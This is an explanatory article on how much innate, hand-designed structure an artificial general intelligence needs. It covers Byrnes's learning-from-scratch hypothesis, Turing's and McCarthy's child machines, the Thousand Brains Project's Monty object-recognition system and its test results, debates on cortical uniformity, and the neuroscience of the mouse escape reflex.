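# Built-in special-purpose structure versus learning from scratch in artificial general intelligence

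## What is built in, what is learned, and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. Researchers disagree about how much of an AGI must be built in before it starts learning. In one family of designs, little is built in. Engineers write a single general-purpose learning module, which builds models from whatever inputs it receives, and copy it many times. Every copy runs the same algorithm, and the rest is learned from experience. These designs appeal partly because some neuroscientists think all parts of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, run roughly the same algorithm. Critics answer that brains also contain a good deal of machinery that isn't learned, including reflexes, a mechanism that picks one action when several compete, chemical signals that reach many regions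 at once and work somewhat like emotions, and innate drives such as hunger. They expect an AGI to need counterparts of at least some of these.

Hardly anyone argues that intelligence is entirely built in or entirely learned. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), who favours more innate machinery in AI, notes that virtually everybody now accepts that genes and experience work together, and that everyone who believes in innate knowledge also accepts that people are born with machinery for learning. He and the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun publicly debated how much innate machinery AI needs, and what kind. Answering that question requires more precise terms than "nature" and "nurture".

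### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, defines learning from scratch in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026). A part of a system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the system at first and become useful only through learning within the system's lifetime. For an animal, "useless" means that the part's signals help the animal survive and reproduce no more often than chance would.

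Byrnes gives two everyday examples of learning from scratch. The first is a deep neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn inputs into outputs. In most deep-learning research the weights start out random, so the network produces garbage until training has changed them. The second is a blank flash drive, which holds no useful information until somebody writes some to it. The comparison fits Byrnes's view of the cortex as an extremely elaborate kind of memory, since a memory is no use to an animal until it has something to recall, though a flash drive is an odd thing to call a learner.

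In Byrnes's account, a brain region that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because it starts with a rule for changing its connections, a rule for computing outputs from moment to moment, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning, which can differ between regions and shift with age. Together these give the region an inductive bias, meaning that it learns some patterns more easily than others, though it still has to learn them. Byrnes says that even a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would count as learning from scratch, though he doubts that the real cortex is like that. Under his definition, the innate part can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that the region's output is not useful before learning.

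Byrnes also thinks people are mistaken when they equate learning from scratch with "nurture". One reason is that he thinks only some parts of the brain learn from scratch. Mice, for instance, have a circuit in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, which detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Another reason is that a learner need not be learning about its surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge how good a song sounds but has no instructions for singing one. A from-scratch learner elsewhere in the brain could learn to sing a good song by trial and error. A naturalist would rightly call the resulting song innate behaviour, although the bird had to learn it.

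Plasticity, neuroscientists' term for lasting change in the brain, is broader still. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain that regulates bodily needs) makes an animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. The change lasts, but the circuit is effectively a counter. Byrnes uses two tests to separate such cases from learning algorithms. The first is how many parameters experience can adjust, which is perhaps one in the counter and thousands or millions in a learning algorithm. The second is whether a bigger version would perform better after training, which makes no sense for a fight counter. He allows for a grey area between the two but says he has not yet found a real example in it. The distinction matters for engineering because giving a reflex an adjustable threshold does not make it a learning algorithm.

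"Innate" here means present before the individual system has learned anything, whatever process put it there. This is different from being present at birth. A fetus may already be learning in the womb, so a newborn's skill could be partly learned, and an innate mechanism may start working only later in life.

### Three questions that people run together

The claim that an AGI needs "built-in structure" could be about when the structure is present, who or what specified it, or what job it does. A part of a system can have almost any combination of timing, origin and function.

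| Part | Innate or learned? | Designed by hand or found by a search? | What does it supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse's link from bird detector to escape | Innate | Found by evolution | Knowledge of a danger, tied to a response |
| The standard for good song in Byrnes's imagined bird | Innate | Found by evolution | A goal |
| The rule that updates a neural network's weights | Innate | Designed by hand | A learning rule |
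| The reward for winning in a program that learns chess | Innate | Designed by hand | A goal |
| The network's weights after training | Learned | Found by training | Knowledge |
| A person's wish to get out of debt | Learned | Found by learning within a lifetime | A goal |

Evolution produced the mouse's escape circuit without a designer, and some automated search might similarly find any innate part an AGI needs. An argument that an AGI needs such a part therefore doesn't show that an engineer has to write it. People often make the two claims together, which makes it easy to miss that the second needs its own argument.

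Confusion about what a part does has caused at least as much trouble. In Marcus's reading, Noam Chomsky's "language acquisition device", a standard example of innate mental structure, is an innate mechanism for learning, so denying that children are born knowing facts about the world does not contradict Chomsky. Goals are distinct from both facts and learning mechanisms, since a system could begin with no facts and a very simple learning rule and still need some way of counting one outcome as better than another.

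Copying a trained network blurs the line between innate and learned. If engineers train a network and then install its weights in a thousand robots, those weights are innate to each robot, even though the original network learned them. Some researchers believe that evolution shaped the cortex in a similar way, and they call this "evolutionary pretraining". Byrnes rejects the phrase because it implies that the cortex can produce useful behaviour before the animal has learned anything, which he denies.

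### A hypothesis about the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch and consists of the cortex, the cerebellum at the back of the head, and the striatum, a deep structure that works closely with the cortex. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are active and useful from birth. It runs its own reflexes and sends the Learning Subsystem the signals, including rewards, that determine what it learns to do. He estimates that the Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, with about 80% in the cortex and striatum together and about 10% in the cerebellum, though a small region can still be indispensable.

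Byrnes presents this as a hypothesis. For some of the support, he cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. But newborn behavior is easy to misinterpret. Two respected books report as fact that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, while according to a rival account, infants stick out their tongues at anything striking, including flashing lights and bursts of music.

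A more unusual argument for learning from scratch is based on the brain's wiring. The adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each of those connections, so he infers that the fine detail is random. If so, the cells that receive these combinations can't use them until they learn which ones carry information. Genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections in a comparable structure. However, the argument applies only to parts of the brain with such mixing layers, which Byrnes says include many areas of the cortex but not all.

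Most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology, without yet reaching a dead end. Others will find this harder to check. He is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree with him, since few have asked the question in this form. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who believe the cortex contains specialised innate modules, would probably reject the hypothesis.

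### Turing's child and McCarthy's

The engineering version of the question goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. Turing estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program able to play the game, and he wanted a quicter way. He attributed an adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience, and proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped there would be so little mechanism that programming it would be easy.

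François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, connects Turing's notebook image to John Locke's picture of the mind as a blank slate. The two are similar, but Turing's child machine has more built in than the image suggests. He described a version built so that events shortly before a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events that lead to a reward become more likely to recur. This machine has an innate learning rule and an innate goal. Turing also noted that if a teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. So he wanted "unemotional" channels as well, through which the machine could receive orders in a symbolic language.

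Turing wrote that opinions might vary about how complex the child machine should be, and that one alternative was to give it a complete system of logical inference from the start. In that version, the machine would be built to carry out a command such as "Do your homework now" once it had classed the command as well established. The link from accepted command to action would be innate, even if the machine learned everything it knew about homework from its teacher.

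Turing expected people to find the right child machine by experiment, trying one, seeing how well it learned, then trying another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection, adding that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness should make progress faster than evolution does. The innate structure would come from both hand design and search. But in a passage that *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes, he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built up a structure the designer already had in mind.

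John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI as a field, thought that Turing's proposed child machine had far too little built in. In *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), he argued that what a child learns about the world depends on innate mental structure, which evolution has fitted to the world. For example, objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them and usually move along continuous paths, and he suggested that children are very likely "designed" to interpret their senses accordingly. In a passage that Simon Sparks (2001) copied into a student commentary, McCarthy wrote that people had proposed since the 1950s to build an artificial baby and let it learn from experience. He said that every actual attempt had failed, and that this was because they started from a baby that takes nothing for granted except its own sensations. The passage does not name Turing, but McCarthy's 2007 slides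 of the same title date the blank-slate baby machine to 1950, the year of Turing's article.

The slides list what a robot child should have from the beginning. Most of the items are very general knowledge, such as that appearance differs from reality, that the world contains three-dimensional objects, and that things come in kinds with properties still to be discovered. One item, focused curiosity, is closer to a drive. In the paper, McCarthy explained the need for focus using the saw marks on the boards of his office wall. Measured as information, there is as much to learn about their pattern as about what is available for lunch, but a baby or robot that pursued both equally would waste its time.

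McCarthy cited experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others with two-month-old babies. One group watched an object pass behind a screen and a second object come out the other side, timed as though the first had hit it. Once the babies lost interest, the experimenters removed the screen. These babies looked longer when the first object stopped short and the second moved anyway than when the two collided. Babies who had not seen the earlier display looked equally long at both. McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how objects move. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the babies had already had time to learn. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has been awake for some 4 million seconds. At that rate, a two-month-old has been awake for well over 2 million, and a good learner might learn a lot in that time. For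 machines, McCarthy suggested that a robot baby could legitimately start with knowledge of collisions and knowledge of hidden objects, as long as the two were not already combined.

McCarthy's appeal to a record of failure has become less convincing. By 2019 Chollet was describing a blank-slate view, in the form of deep learning, as increasingly the dominant framework for AI research. But McCarthy's other reason does not depend on that record. He argued that the main features of the world have been stable for billions of years and that no animal should have to discover them afresh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* makes a similar but more cautious argument, that innate knowledge is plausible where a feature of the world has stayed constant through our evolution and knowing about it is crucial for survival.

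### The argument

McCarthy mostly wanted to add knowledge. The present case for built-in parts doesn't depend on that. On this view, even if the learning modules learn on their own that objects persist, modules alone leave a system with no protection early in its life, no way to settle on one action, and no goals. *The Enigma of Intelligence*, a chapter hosted by the Center for Evolutionary Psychology in Santa Barbara, lists the propositions of a directly opposed view. On that view, specialised programs are inflexible and would reduce a system's intelligence, so humans must have become intelligent by giving up instincts in favour of general-purpose learning.

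The case for built-in parts consists of three claims, about what is needed (premises 1 to 5), who must do the work (premise 6) and what designers can omit (premise 7). A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two. Premise 7 is only about capability. Some of the instincts it covers may underlie the wish to behave morally, which would be a reason to keep them even in a machine that could think well without them.

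1. An AGI can consist mostly of copies of one learning module. These modules learn from scratch, so at first their outputs do the system no good.
2. Some responses have to work before the modules have learned them, or in situations where a single mistake would be fatal. Only innate reflexes can provide these.
3. Modules working in parallel will favour incompatible actions, and the system has one body, or one of some other resource, to act with. Copies of a modelling algorithm do not resolve such conflicts by themselves, so the system needs a separate mechanism for action selection.
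4. Each module receives only part of the system's information, yet some situations require many modules to change how they learn or act at the same time. That takes global signals, each a single value broadcast to many modules at once.
5. Learning to model the world does not make a system prefer one state of the world to another. Innate drives have to supply the rewards and penalties from which its goals develop.
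6. Training and automated search will not produce these innate parts dependably, so people have to engineer them by hand.
7. General intelligence does not require most human instincts, including the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and status-seeking.

An AGI made mostly of identical learning modules also needs a limited set of built-in, special-purpose parts. People have to design those parts, but they can leave out most human instincts without making the system less intelligent.

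## How a system of identical learning modules works, and what it leaves open

Monty is an unusually literal attempt to build a machine out of copies of one learning module. It is open-source software from the Thousand Brains Project, a research group, and is named after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed that the cortex repeats a single unit many times. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out the design, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative tests. Sensor modules turn raw input into standard messages, learning modules build models of objects and recognise them, and a motor system moves the sensors. The learning modules are the part that the project bases on the cortex.

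### Recognising a mug

Suppose Monty has already learned 77 household objects, and the experimenters put a mug in front of it in a simulator. Its camera records colour and depth for only a small patch of the mug, 64 by 64 pixels. The sensor module reduces the patch to the point at its centre and sends a message about that point, φₜ = {xₜ, Rₜ, nₜ}. xₜ is the point's location relative to Monty's body at step t. Rₜ is the orientation of the surface, which the module gets from the direction perpendicular to the surface and the directions in which the surface curves most and least. nₜ holds other features, such as colour and how sharply the surface curves. Location and orientation together make up a pose. All of Monty's components exchange messages in this format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol, so an engineer can add a different sensor without redesigning the learning module.

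The learning module compares the message with its stored models. A model is a set of points, each with a location, an orientation and some features, in a coordinate system fixed to the object. In training, Monty moved its sensor over each object while the module stored what the sensor detected at each location. The module tracked the sensor's location by adding up its movements. The experimenters supplied each object's identity and orientation.

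A single patch of curved surface could belong to many objects, so the module starts with a large set of hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and a score for the evidence so far. For each stored point, the module calculates how the object would have to be rotated for that point to match what the sensor has just detected. This rotation is R(object) = R(sensed) × R(stored)ᵀ, where ᵀ marks the reverse of a rotation. Monty can therefore recognise an object at an angle it never encountered in training.

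Then the sensor moves by v. For each hypothesis, the module converts v into the object's own coordinates and adds it to the previous location, so that x(new) = x(old) + R(object)⁻¹v. It then checks the stored points near the new location. A match raises the hypothesis's score, and a mismatch in surface orientation lowers it. A mismatch in colour does not lower it, because the designers wanted shape to count for more than colour. The distances and directions between patches distinguish a mug from a bowl, even though each patch alone would fit both equally well. The module stops once its leading hypothesis is ahead of all the others by a fixed margin. If none has that lead after 500 steps, the module stops anyway and Monty's answer is the leading hypothesis. If several rotations of the same object stay level in score for long enough, the module reports that the object is symmetrical.

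Random movement would get there eventually, but the module can also request a useful view. Say the two leading hypotheses are a mug and a soup can. The module lines up its models of the two and looks for the point on the mug that is farthest from any part of the can:

i* = argmaxᵢ minⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖

where the a's are points on the likelier object and the b's are points on its rival. That point is on the mug's handle. The module sends the motor system a goal state, which is the pose the sensor needs in order to look there, and the motor system works out how to reach it. In these tests the simulated sensor simply jumped to the spot.

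Several modules, each sensing its own patch of the mug, can finish sooner by voting. Each module takes its better-scoring hypotheses, rescales their scores to run from −1 to 1, and shifts each location by the distance between its sensor and the receiving module's sensor before sending them. If the hypothesis is a mug facing left, with the sender's sensor on the rim, the shifted location might be on the handle. The receiving module then raises the scores of its own hypotheses that place its sensor near that location. The two modules' hypotheses must match on the mug's position and orientation, as well as on the object being a mug.

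### How well Monty performs

Leadholm and colleagues first tested recognition under increasingly difficult conditions. Monty had not encountered any of the disturbances in training.

| Condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations used in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same rotations, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
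| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noise, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors in the sensed location, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The all-blue result is the most informative because many household objects have similar shapes, and even people would struggle to tell some of them apart without colour or texture.

Voting cut the number of steps substantially as the experimenters added modules, while accuracy stayed roughly level. The goal states helped less. With a finger-like sensor that moves along surfaces, they raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. That sensor already did well with a fixed rule for following rims, handles and other strongly curved parts, which doesn't use the learned models. The sensor could also reach the far side of an object, which a camera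 pivoting in one place cannot see, so the rule may not fully explain its performance.

The comparisons with deep learning used vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% of them correctly at new angles, against about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views it named 88%, though its average error in rotation was still 46 degrees. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at judging rotation. When the systems learned the 77 objects one at a time, Monty lost a little accuracy, whereas the pretrained transformer overwrote much of what it had learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

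Monty's inductive bias explains much of these results. Monty starts with a three-dimensional coordinate system, and its sensor module gives it the location and surface orientation of each point. The transformer also received depth, but only as an extra image channel, and it had to learn how depth relates to an object's shape and rotation. Monty also stores each object in a separate coordinate system, so learning about a fork doesn't change its model of a mug. One objection is that Monty's memory keeps growing. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty held about 4 million parameters after learning all 77 objects, compared with about 86 million in the transformer, and that an earlier model of the same general kind resisted forgetting even with a fixed capacity. They also estimate that training Monty took 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training the pretrained transformer.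 That ratio overstates Monty's advantage, because nearly all of the transformer's training was on images from more than 21,000 other categories.

The computation Monty needs to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. That is manageable with 77 objects but would be a serious problem for a system that had learned as many as a person has. Leadholm and colleagues suggest that merging models and reusing their parts would help, but they have not yet shown this.

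The tests are also narrow, and the project's own staff ran them. Every object was alone and motionless in a simulator, and a teacher supplied the labels. The tests did not cover learning without labels, objects made of other objects, or things that move or change. According to the theory behind Monty, the same kind of module should be able to learn abstract subjects such as mathematics, but these experiments provide no evidence for or against this.

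Much of this small system is innate. Before Monty has learned anything, it can extract surface orientation from pixels, track locations in three dimensions and follow curved edges. It also starts with a rule for choosing an informative next view, although it can't use that rule until it has learned some models to compare. Leadholm and colleagues describe the rules for following edges and choosing views as innate policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. People engineered all of these parts by hand. The learning modules still learn from scratch in the sense used here, because a module with no stored models can't produce useful output.

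### One algorithm for the whole cortex?

Mountcastle based his proposal on recordings from the cortex, where neighbouring cells, especially those in the same vertical column, tend to share inputs and respond to similar things. He suggested that the cortex consists of many such columns, all performing much the same operation, and that one area does vision and another hearing mainly because of what each is connected to. In the project's forum thread *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a user asked whether Monty would have anything like the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning. A team member, replying to markellingsen, gave rough figures of 150,000 columns of 100,000 neurons each. Viviane Clay, one of Monty's designers, added that the team does not plan to model the prefrontal cortex separately, because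 it expects the same basic algorithm there as everywhere else.

Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues go further than Mountcastle. In their Thousand Brains Theory, each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor has moved, even though it receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* on Monty gives two arguments for this. A column could predict its next input much better if it took movement into account, and doing so for movement in any direction requires something like a three-dimensional model. Columns with different inputs also need to agree on what they are sensing, which is easier if they exchange stable hypotheses about objects rather than features that change from moment to moment. Both arguments concern what would be useful for a column to do, which is weaker evidence than measuring what columns do.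 The project's staff acknowledge that they don't know exactly which objects a column in the first visual area of the cortex would represent.

On the forum, Clay describes the common algorithm as a key premise of the theory. That is more accurate than the Thousand Brains Project's description of it elsewhere as "one of the most important discoveries about the brain", which is too strong.

The best-known evidence for the premise comes from ferrets. In newborn animals, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that normally passes on sound, but only on one side of the brain. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), they describe training the animals to give one response to sounds and another to lights that the normal side could see. When they later showed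 a light that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets gave the response for lights rather than the one for sounds. The animals could also use that pathway to tell striped patterns apart, though not patterns as fine as normal vision can resolve.

So what a piece of sensory cortex does depends heavily on its input, as one would expect if the auditory and visual areas ran the same algorithm. But the experiment compared only two sensory areas, in animals whose brains were still developing, so it provides little evidence about areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The animals' vision may have been poorer because the auditory cortex is less suited to images, or just because the surgery gave it a worse signal.

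Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, used the ferrets as part of a broader argument in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He argued that the brain learns nearly all of its important mental algorithms during life, rather than getting them ready-made from evolution. His list of innate features still includes the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. So even a strong advocate of general-purpose learning accepts something like innate drives and, depending on what the simple circuits do, perhaps reflexes.

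The anatomical evidence is more mixed. The cortex has six layers nearly everywhere, but over a century of mapping, anatomists have divided it into dozens of areas whose layers differ in thickness and cell type. The Thousand Brains Theory assigns a column's incoming features to layer 4, but many anatomists have held that the adult motor cortex has no layer 4. Yamawaki and colleagues (2014) later found cells in the mouse motor cortex that have the connections expected of that layer, which suggests that the motor cortex differs less from other areas than it appears to under a microscope. Horton and Adams, in *The cortical column* (2005), questioned whether columns matter. Some squirrel monkeys lack the columns that separate input from the two eyes, yet they seem to see just as well as those that have them.

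Genes also mark out areas of the cortex before experience can. Miyashita-Lin and colleagues (1999) studied mutant mice in which fibres from the thalamus never reach the cortex. At birth, the boundaries between regions with different gene activity were still in their normal places.

These findings are hard to reconcile with identical columns everywhere. They fit a looser version of cortical uniformity, in which areas run roughly the same algorithm with different settings and connections. But this version is so flexible that it is difficult to test unless its supporters specify how large a difference between areas would count against it. Whether the cortex is uniform matters less to an engineer, who could copy one module many times and adjust the settings of each copy. Such a machine might work even if the cortex turned out to be much more varied than Mountcastle thought.

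### Evolved modularity

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby defend a nearly opposite account of the mind. In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Primer* (1997), they compare it to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools for tasks such as choosing food, recognising faces and avoiding predators. They argue that natural selection favours specialised mechanisms because a procedure that works well for one of these problems usually works badly for another.

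Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence is a reasoning test. People see four cards and choose which to turn over to check whether any card breaks a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Fewer than a quarter choose correctly when the rule is arbitrary. Between 65% and 80% choose correctly when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that breaking it is cheating. People do well even when the rule describes a strange, unfamiliar custom. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that humans have specialised machinery for detecting cheats.

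The participants, however, were adults with years of experience with rules and people who break them. They could have learned the general pattern of cheating and applied it to an unfamiliar custom. So the experiments are better evidence that adults reason in specialised ways than that this specialisation is innate.

Cosmides and Tooby's second argument concerns standards of success. A learner improves by correcting its mistakes, but what counts as a mistake differs between choosing a meal, choosing a mate and helping a relative. They argue that no general-purpose learner could discover these standards by observation alone, so evolution must have supplied them. This is a good argument for several innate standards of success, but it doesn't require several innate kinds of cortex, because the standards could come from what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. A fairly uniform cortex could then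 learn specialised skills guided by specialised drives.

### What the modules do not supply

Monty's modules vote on what an object is and where it is, but two modules could agree on both and still send the motor system different goal states, such as one for a mug's handle and one for its rim. The motor system then acts on the goal state with the highest confidence. Leadholm and colleagues intend this confidence value to represent how important it is to act on the goal, but they calculate it by dividing the module's evidence for its leading hypothesis by the number of observations the module has received. They call this a simple heuristic, and it is reasonable when every module is identifying the same object, since the best-informed module probably proposes the most useful place to look next.

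Letting the most confident module choose the action would be a poor rule for a robot with more than one thing to do. A module with high confidence that it had detected a mug would override one with slightly lower confidence that it had detected a fire, even though the fire is more urgent. The project has not yet had to solve this problem, because Monty's movements change only what it senses. Leadholm and colleagues list coordinating actions that change the outside world among the important matters they have not considered. Vertebrate brains seem to have dedicated machinery for choosing between actions, mainly in the basal ganglia.

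A module stops looking and outputs its answer once its leading hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others. An engineer can widen that margin when accuracy matters more than speed, though the experimenters used one setting for all their tests. An animal that hears a twig snap needs to change many such settings at once, but Monty's modules have no way to signal danger to one another.

Some of Monty's actions bypass the learning modules. The white paper by Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins puts model-free policies in the motor system, which has no access to the learned models of objects. These policies turn sensory input directly into movement. They can be innate or learned, and the innate ones can include reflexes. In the 2025 tests, for example, the motor system reverses its last movement if the depth reading changes suddenly, which suggests that the camera has slipped off the object. It would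 do this whether the object was a mug or a spoon, even if Monty had learned neither.

The project's staff associate this sort of control with the parts of the brain below the cortex. In the FAQ, they say that deep learning might eventually have a role in "sub-cortical" processing (extracting simple features and running model-free policies), but they intend to avoid it until it proves essential. They allow that something like deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, might support this part of the system in the long term. But they most want to explain how the cortex learns models, which they maintain it does without reward. They cite the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments from the 1940s, in which rats learned the layout of a maze before there was any food in it.

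Something still had to make those rats explore the maze, and where they went determined what they could learn. A system can build models without being rewarded for them, but it needs some way to direct its attention. In Monty this is built in. Its camera scans each new object in a spiral because its designers wrote that rule.

The same issue comes up with goals. A module can break a large task into smaller ones and pass them on as goal states, so the goal of making coffee might produce a goal of finding a mug. But the goal of making coffee also has to come from somewhere, and the chain of larger goals behind it must end eventually. The white paper allows for an innate requirement at the top of this hierarchy, though its main text gives no account of emotions. In the 2025 tests, the experimenters chose the overall goal, which was to identify an object and its pose.

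This omission is deliberate. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, Hawkins said that people are not born as blank slates and that language is in some sense built into the brain. He added that his group studies only the neocortex (the greater part of the cortex), and that other parts of the brain are heavily involved in emotions and in how people treat one another. Those parts include Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, and Monty is an attempt to build the learner without it. *Inner alignment in the brain*, an essay on how the brain directs its own learning, says that the neocortex also sends information back down to the structures that reward it.

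When markellingsen asked whether such a system would be amoral, Clay compared the question to asking whether a map has ethics, and said that the human user decides what to do with Monty's models. If a user always supplies the goal, the system may not need drives of its own. It would still need a way to turn the user's request into a goal state and give it priority over any others the modules generate, which stored models of objects such as mugs don't provide. Turing's child machine could likewise learn what homework was, but had to be built to do it when told. A machine that works for long periods without instructions also needs some basis for preferring one outcome to another, because it will face choices its user never mentioned.

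## Reflexes and innate detectors

Monty automatically reverses when its camera slips off an object. This is a reflex, a fixed link from a detected cue to a response. Premise 2 is that an AGI needs reflexes because some responses can't wait for learning. Animals have many reflexes, and neuroscientists have traced one of them, the mouse's escape from an approaching bird, most of the way from the eye to the command to run. That makes it a good case for examining what a reflex contains and how much of it is innate.

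### How a mouse escapes from a bird

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice one at a time into a box 48 centimetres square, with a monitor covering most of the ceiling and a nest in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared on the grey screen directly above the mouse. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the animal's field of view in 250 milliseconds, then stayed that size for another 250. The display repeated this 15 times. The first time they encountered the disc, most of the ten mice in the basic experiment ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three started running within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing.

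The cue is quite specific. No mouse fled within a second when the expanding disc was white, when a white disc shrank, or when a disc of constant size simply got darker. A dark disc expanding beneath a transparent floor caused no escapes. Expanding the disc ten times more slowly made it ineffective, and ten times faster made it less effective. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* reports escapes in 42 of 56 trials with the disc overhead but only 36 of 68 with the disc to one side, where the typical delay rose from 0.45 to 1.79 seconds. So the mouse has a detector for dark edges spreading outwards overhead at a certain speed, and it doesn't need an innate concept of a bird because in the wild those edges often belong to one.

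The eye sends signals directly to the superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the brainstem that processes vision and other senses. The colliculus connects directly to the periaqueductal gray, a region deeper in the brainstem that triggers escape. The review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes this as a short pathway from detecting a threat to running away from it.

A mouse that fled from every passing shadow would have little time to eat, so the circuit also needs a threshold. In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues recorded from both regions in freely moving mice. Activity in the colliculus reflected how intense the threat was. Excitatory cells in the periaqueductal gray reflected only whether the mouse escaped, and they controlled how vigorously it ran. The connection between the two regions is weak and unreliable,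 so only strong, sustained activity gets across. It does so because cells in the colliculus excite one another and a rapid series of signals temporarily strengthens the connection. The team then inactivated this connection to confirm that it provides the threshold, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Fright and flight* (2018).

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes a newer preprint from the same laboratory about the receiving cells. These cells are silent while a mouse explores, but they need thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other areas of the brain. Some fire even when the mouse stays put, and whether it runs depends on how many fire. They respond the same way to threatening sounds and sights. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) found in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*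 that inhibitory cells in the same region also help to control escape.

The cortex seems to play little part in the basic response. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) silenced several higher visual areas of the cortex in mice that had never seen the disc, and the mice escaped as readily as usual.

Evolution can apparently change the threshold without changing the detector. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compared two closely related species of deer mouse, one from dense vegetation and one from open fields. All the animals were born in the laboratory, so different experiences in the wild can't explain the results. When the disc had 72% contrast, 24 of 25 mice from the dense-vegetation species escaped, but only 6 of 28 from the open-field species, which mostly froze. At full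 contrast, escape rates did not differ significantly. Cells in the upper layer of the colliculus were equally sensitive to contrast in both species, and the difference appeared further along, in the periaqueductal gray. Stimulating cells there made the dense-vegetation species speed up but had no such effect on the open-field species. Freezing may be the better choice in an open field, where a running mouse is easy to spot.

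### When mistakes are fatal

Premise 2 also refers to situations in which a single mistake would be fatal. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a mouse without the reflex needs ten encounters with birds to learn to flee from them, and that each encounter has a 0.3 probability of killing it. Its chance of surviving all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If a reflex cuts the risk to 0.05 per encounter, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

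Mice may need fewer than ten encounters to learn, since they might also learn from near misses or by watching other mice. If two encounters were enough, 49% of the learners would survive both, compared with 90% of the mice with the reflex. Faster learning can only narrow the gap, because the first encounter is still more dangerous without the reflex.

The learners also gain little from ending up with a better response. Suppose their risk falls to 0.01 per encounter after the ten lessons, while the reflex group's stays at 0.05. The learners don't catch up with the reflex group until about the 84th encounter, when roughly 99% of both groups are dead. If a third group had the reflex for the first ten encounters and the better learned response after that, about 28% would still be alive at that point. In this example, the reflex is most valuable because it keeps the mouse alive long enough to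 learn.

False alarms do much less harm. A mouse that runs from a harmless shadow loses some time and perhaps a meal, so it can safely start out too nervous and learn when to stay put. Mice do learn this. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022), Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues confined mice to one part of an arena and showed them 24 sets of expanding spots with gradually increasing contrast. Afterwards, the mice ran from the spots in about 3% of trials, compared with about 95% for untrained mice. The effect lasted for at least two weeks. The trained mice still fled from a loud noise in the same place, so they had not just become fearless or learned that the place was safe.

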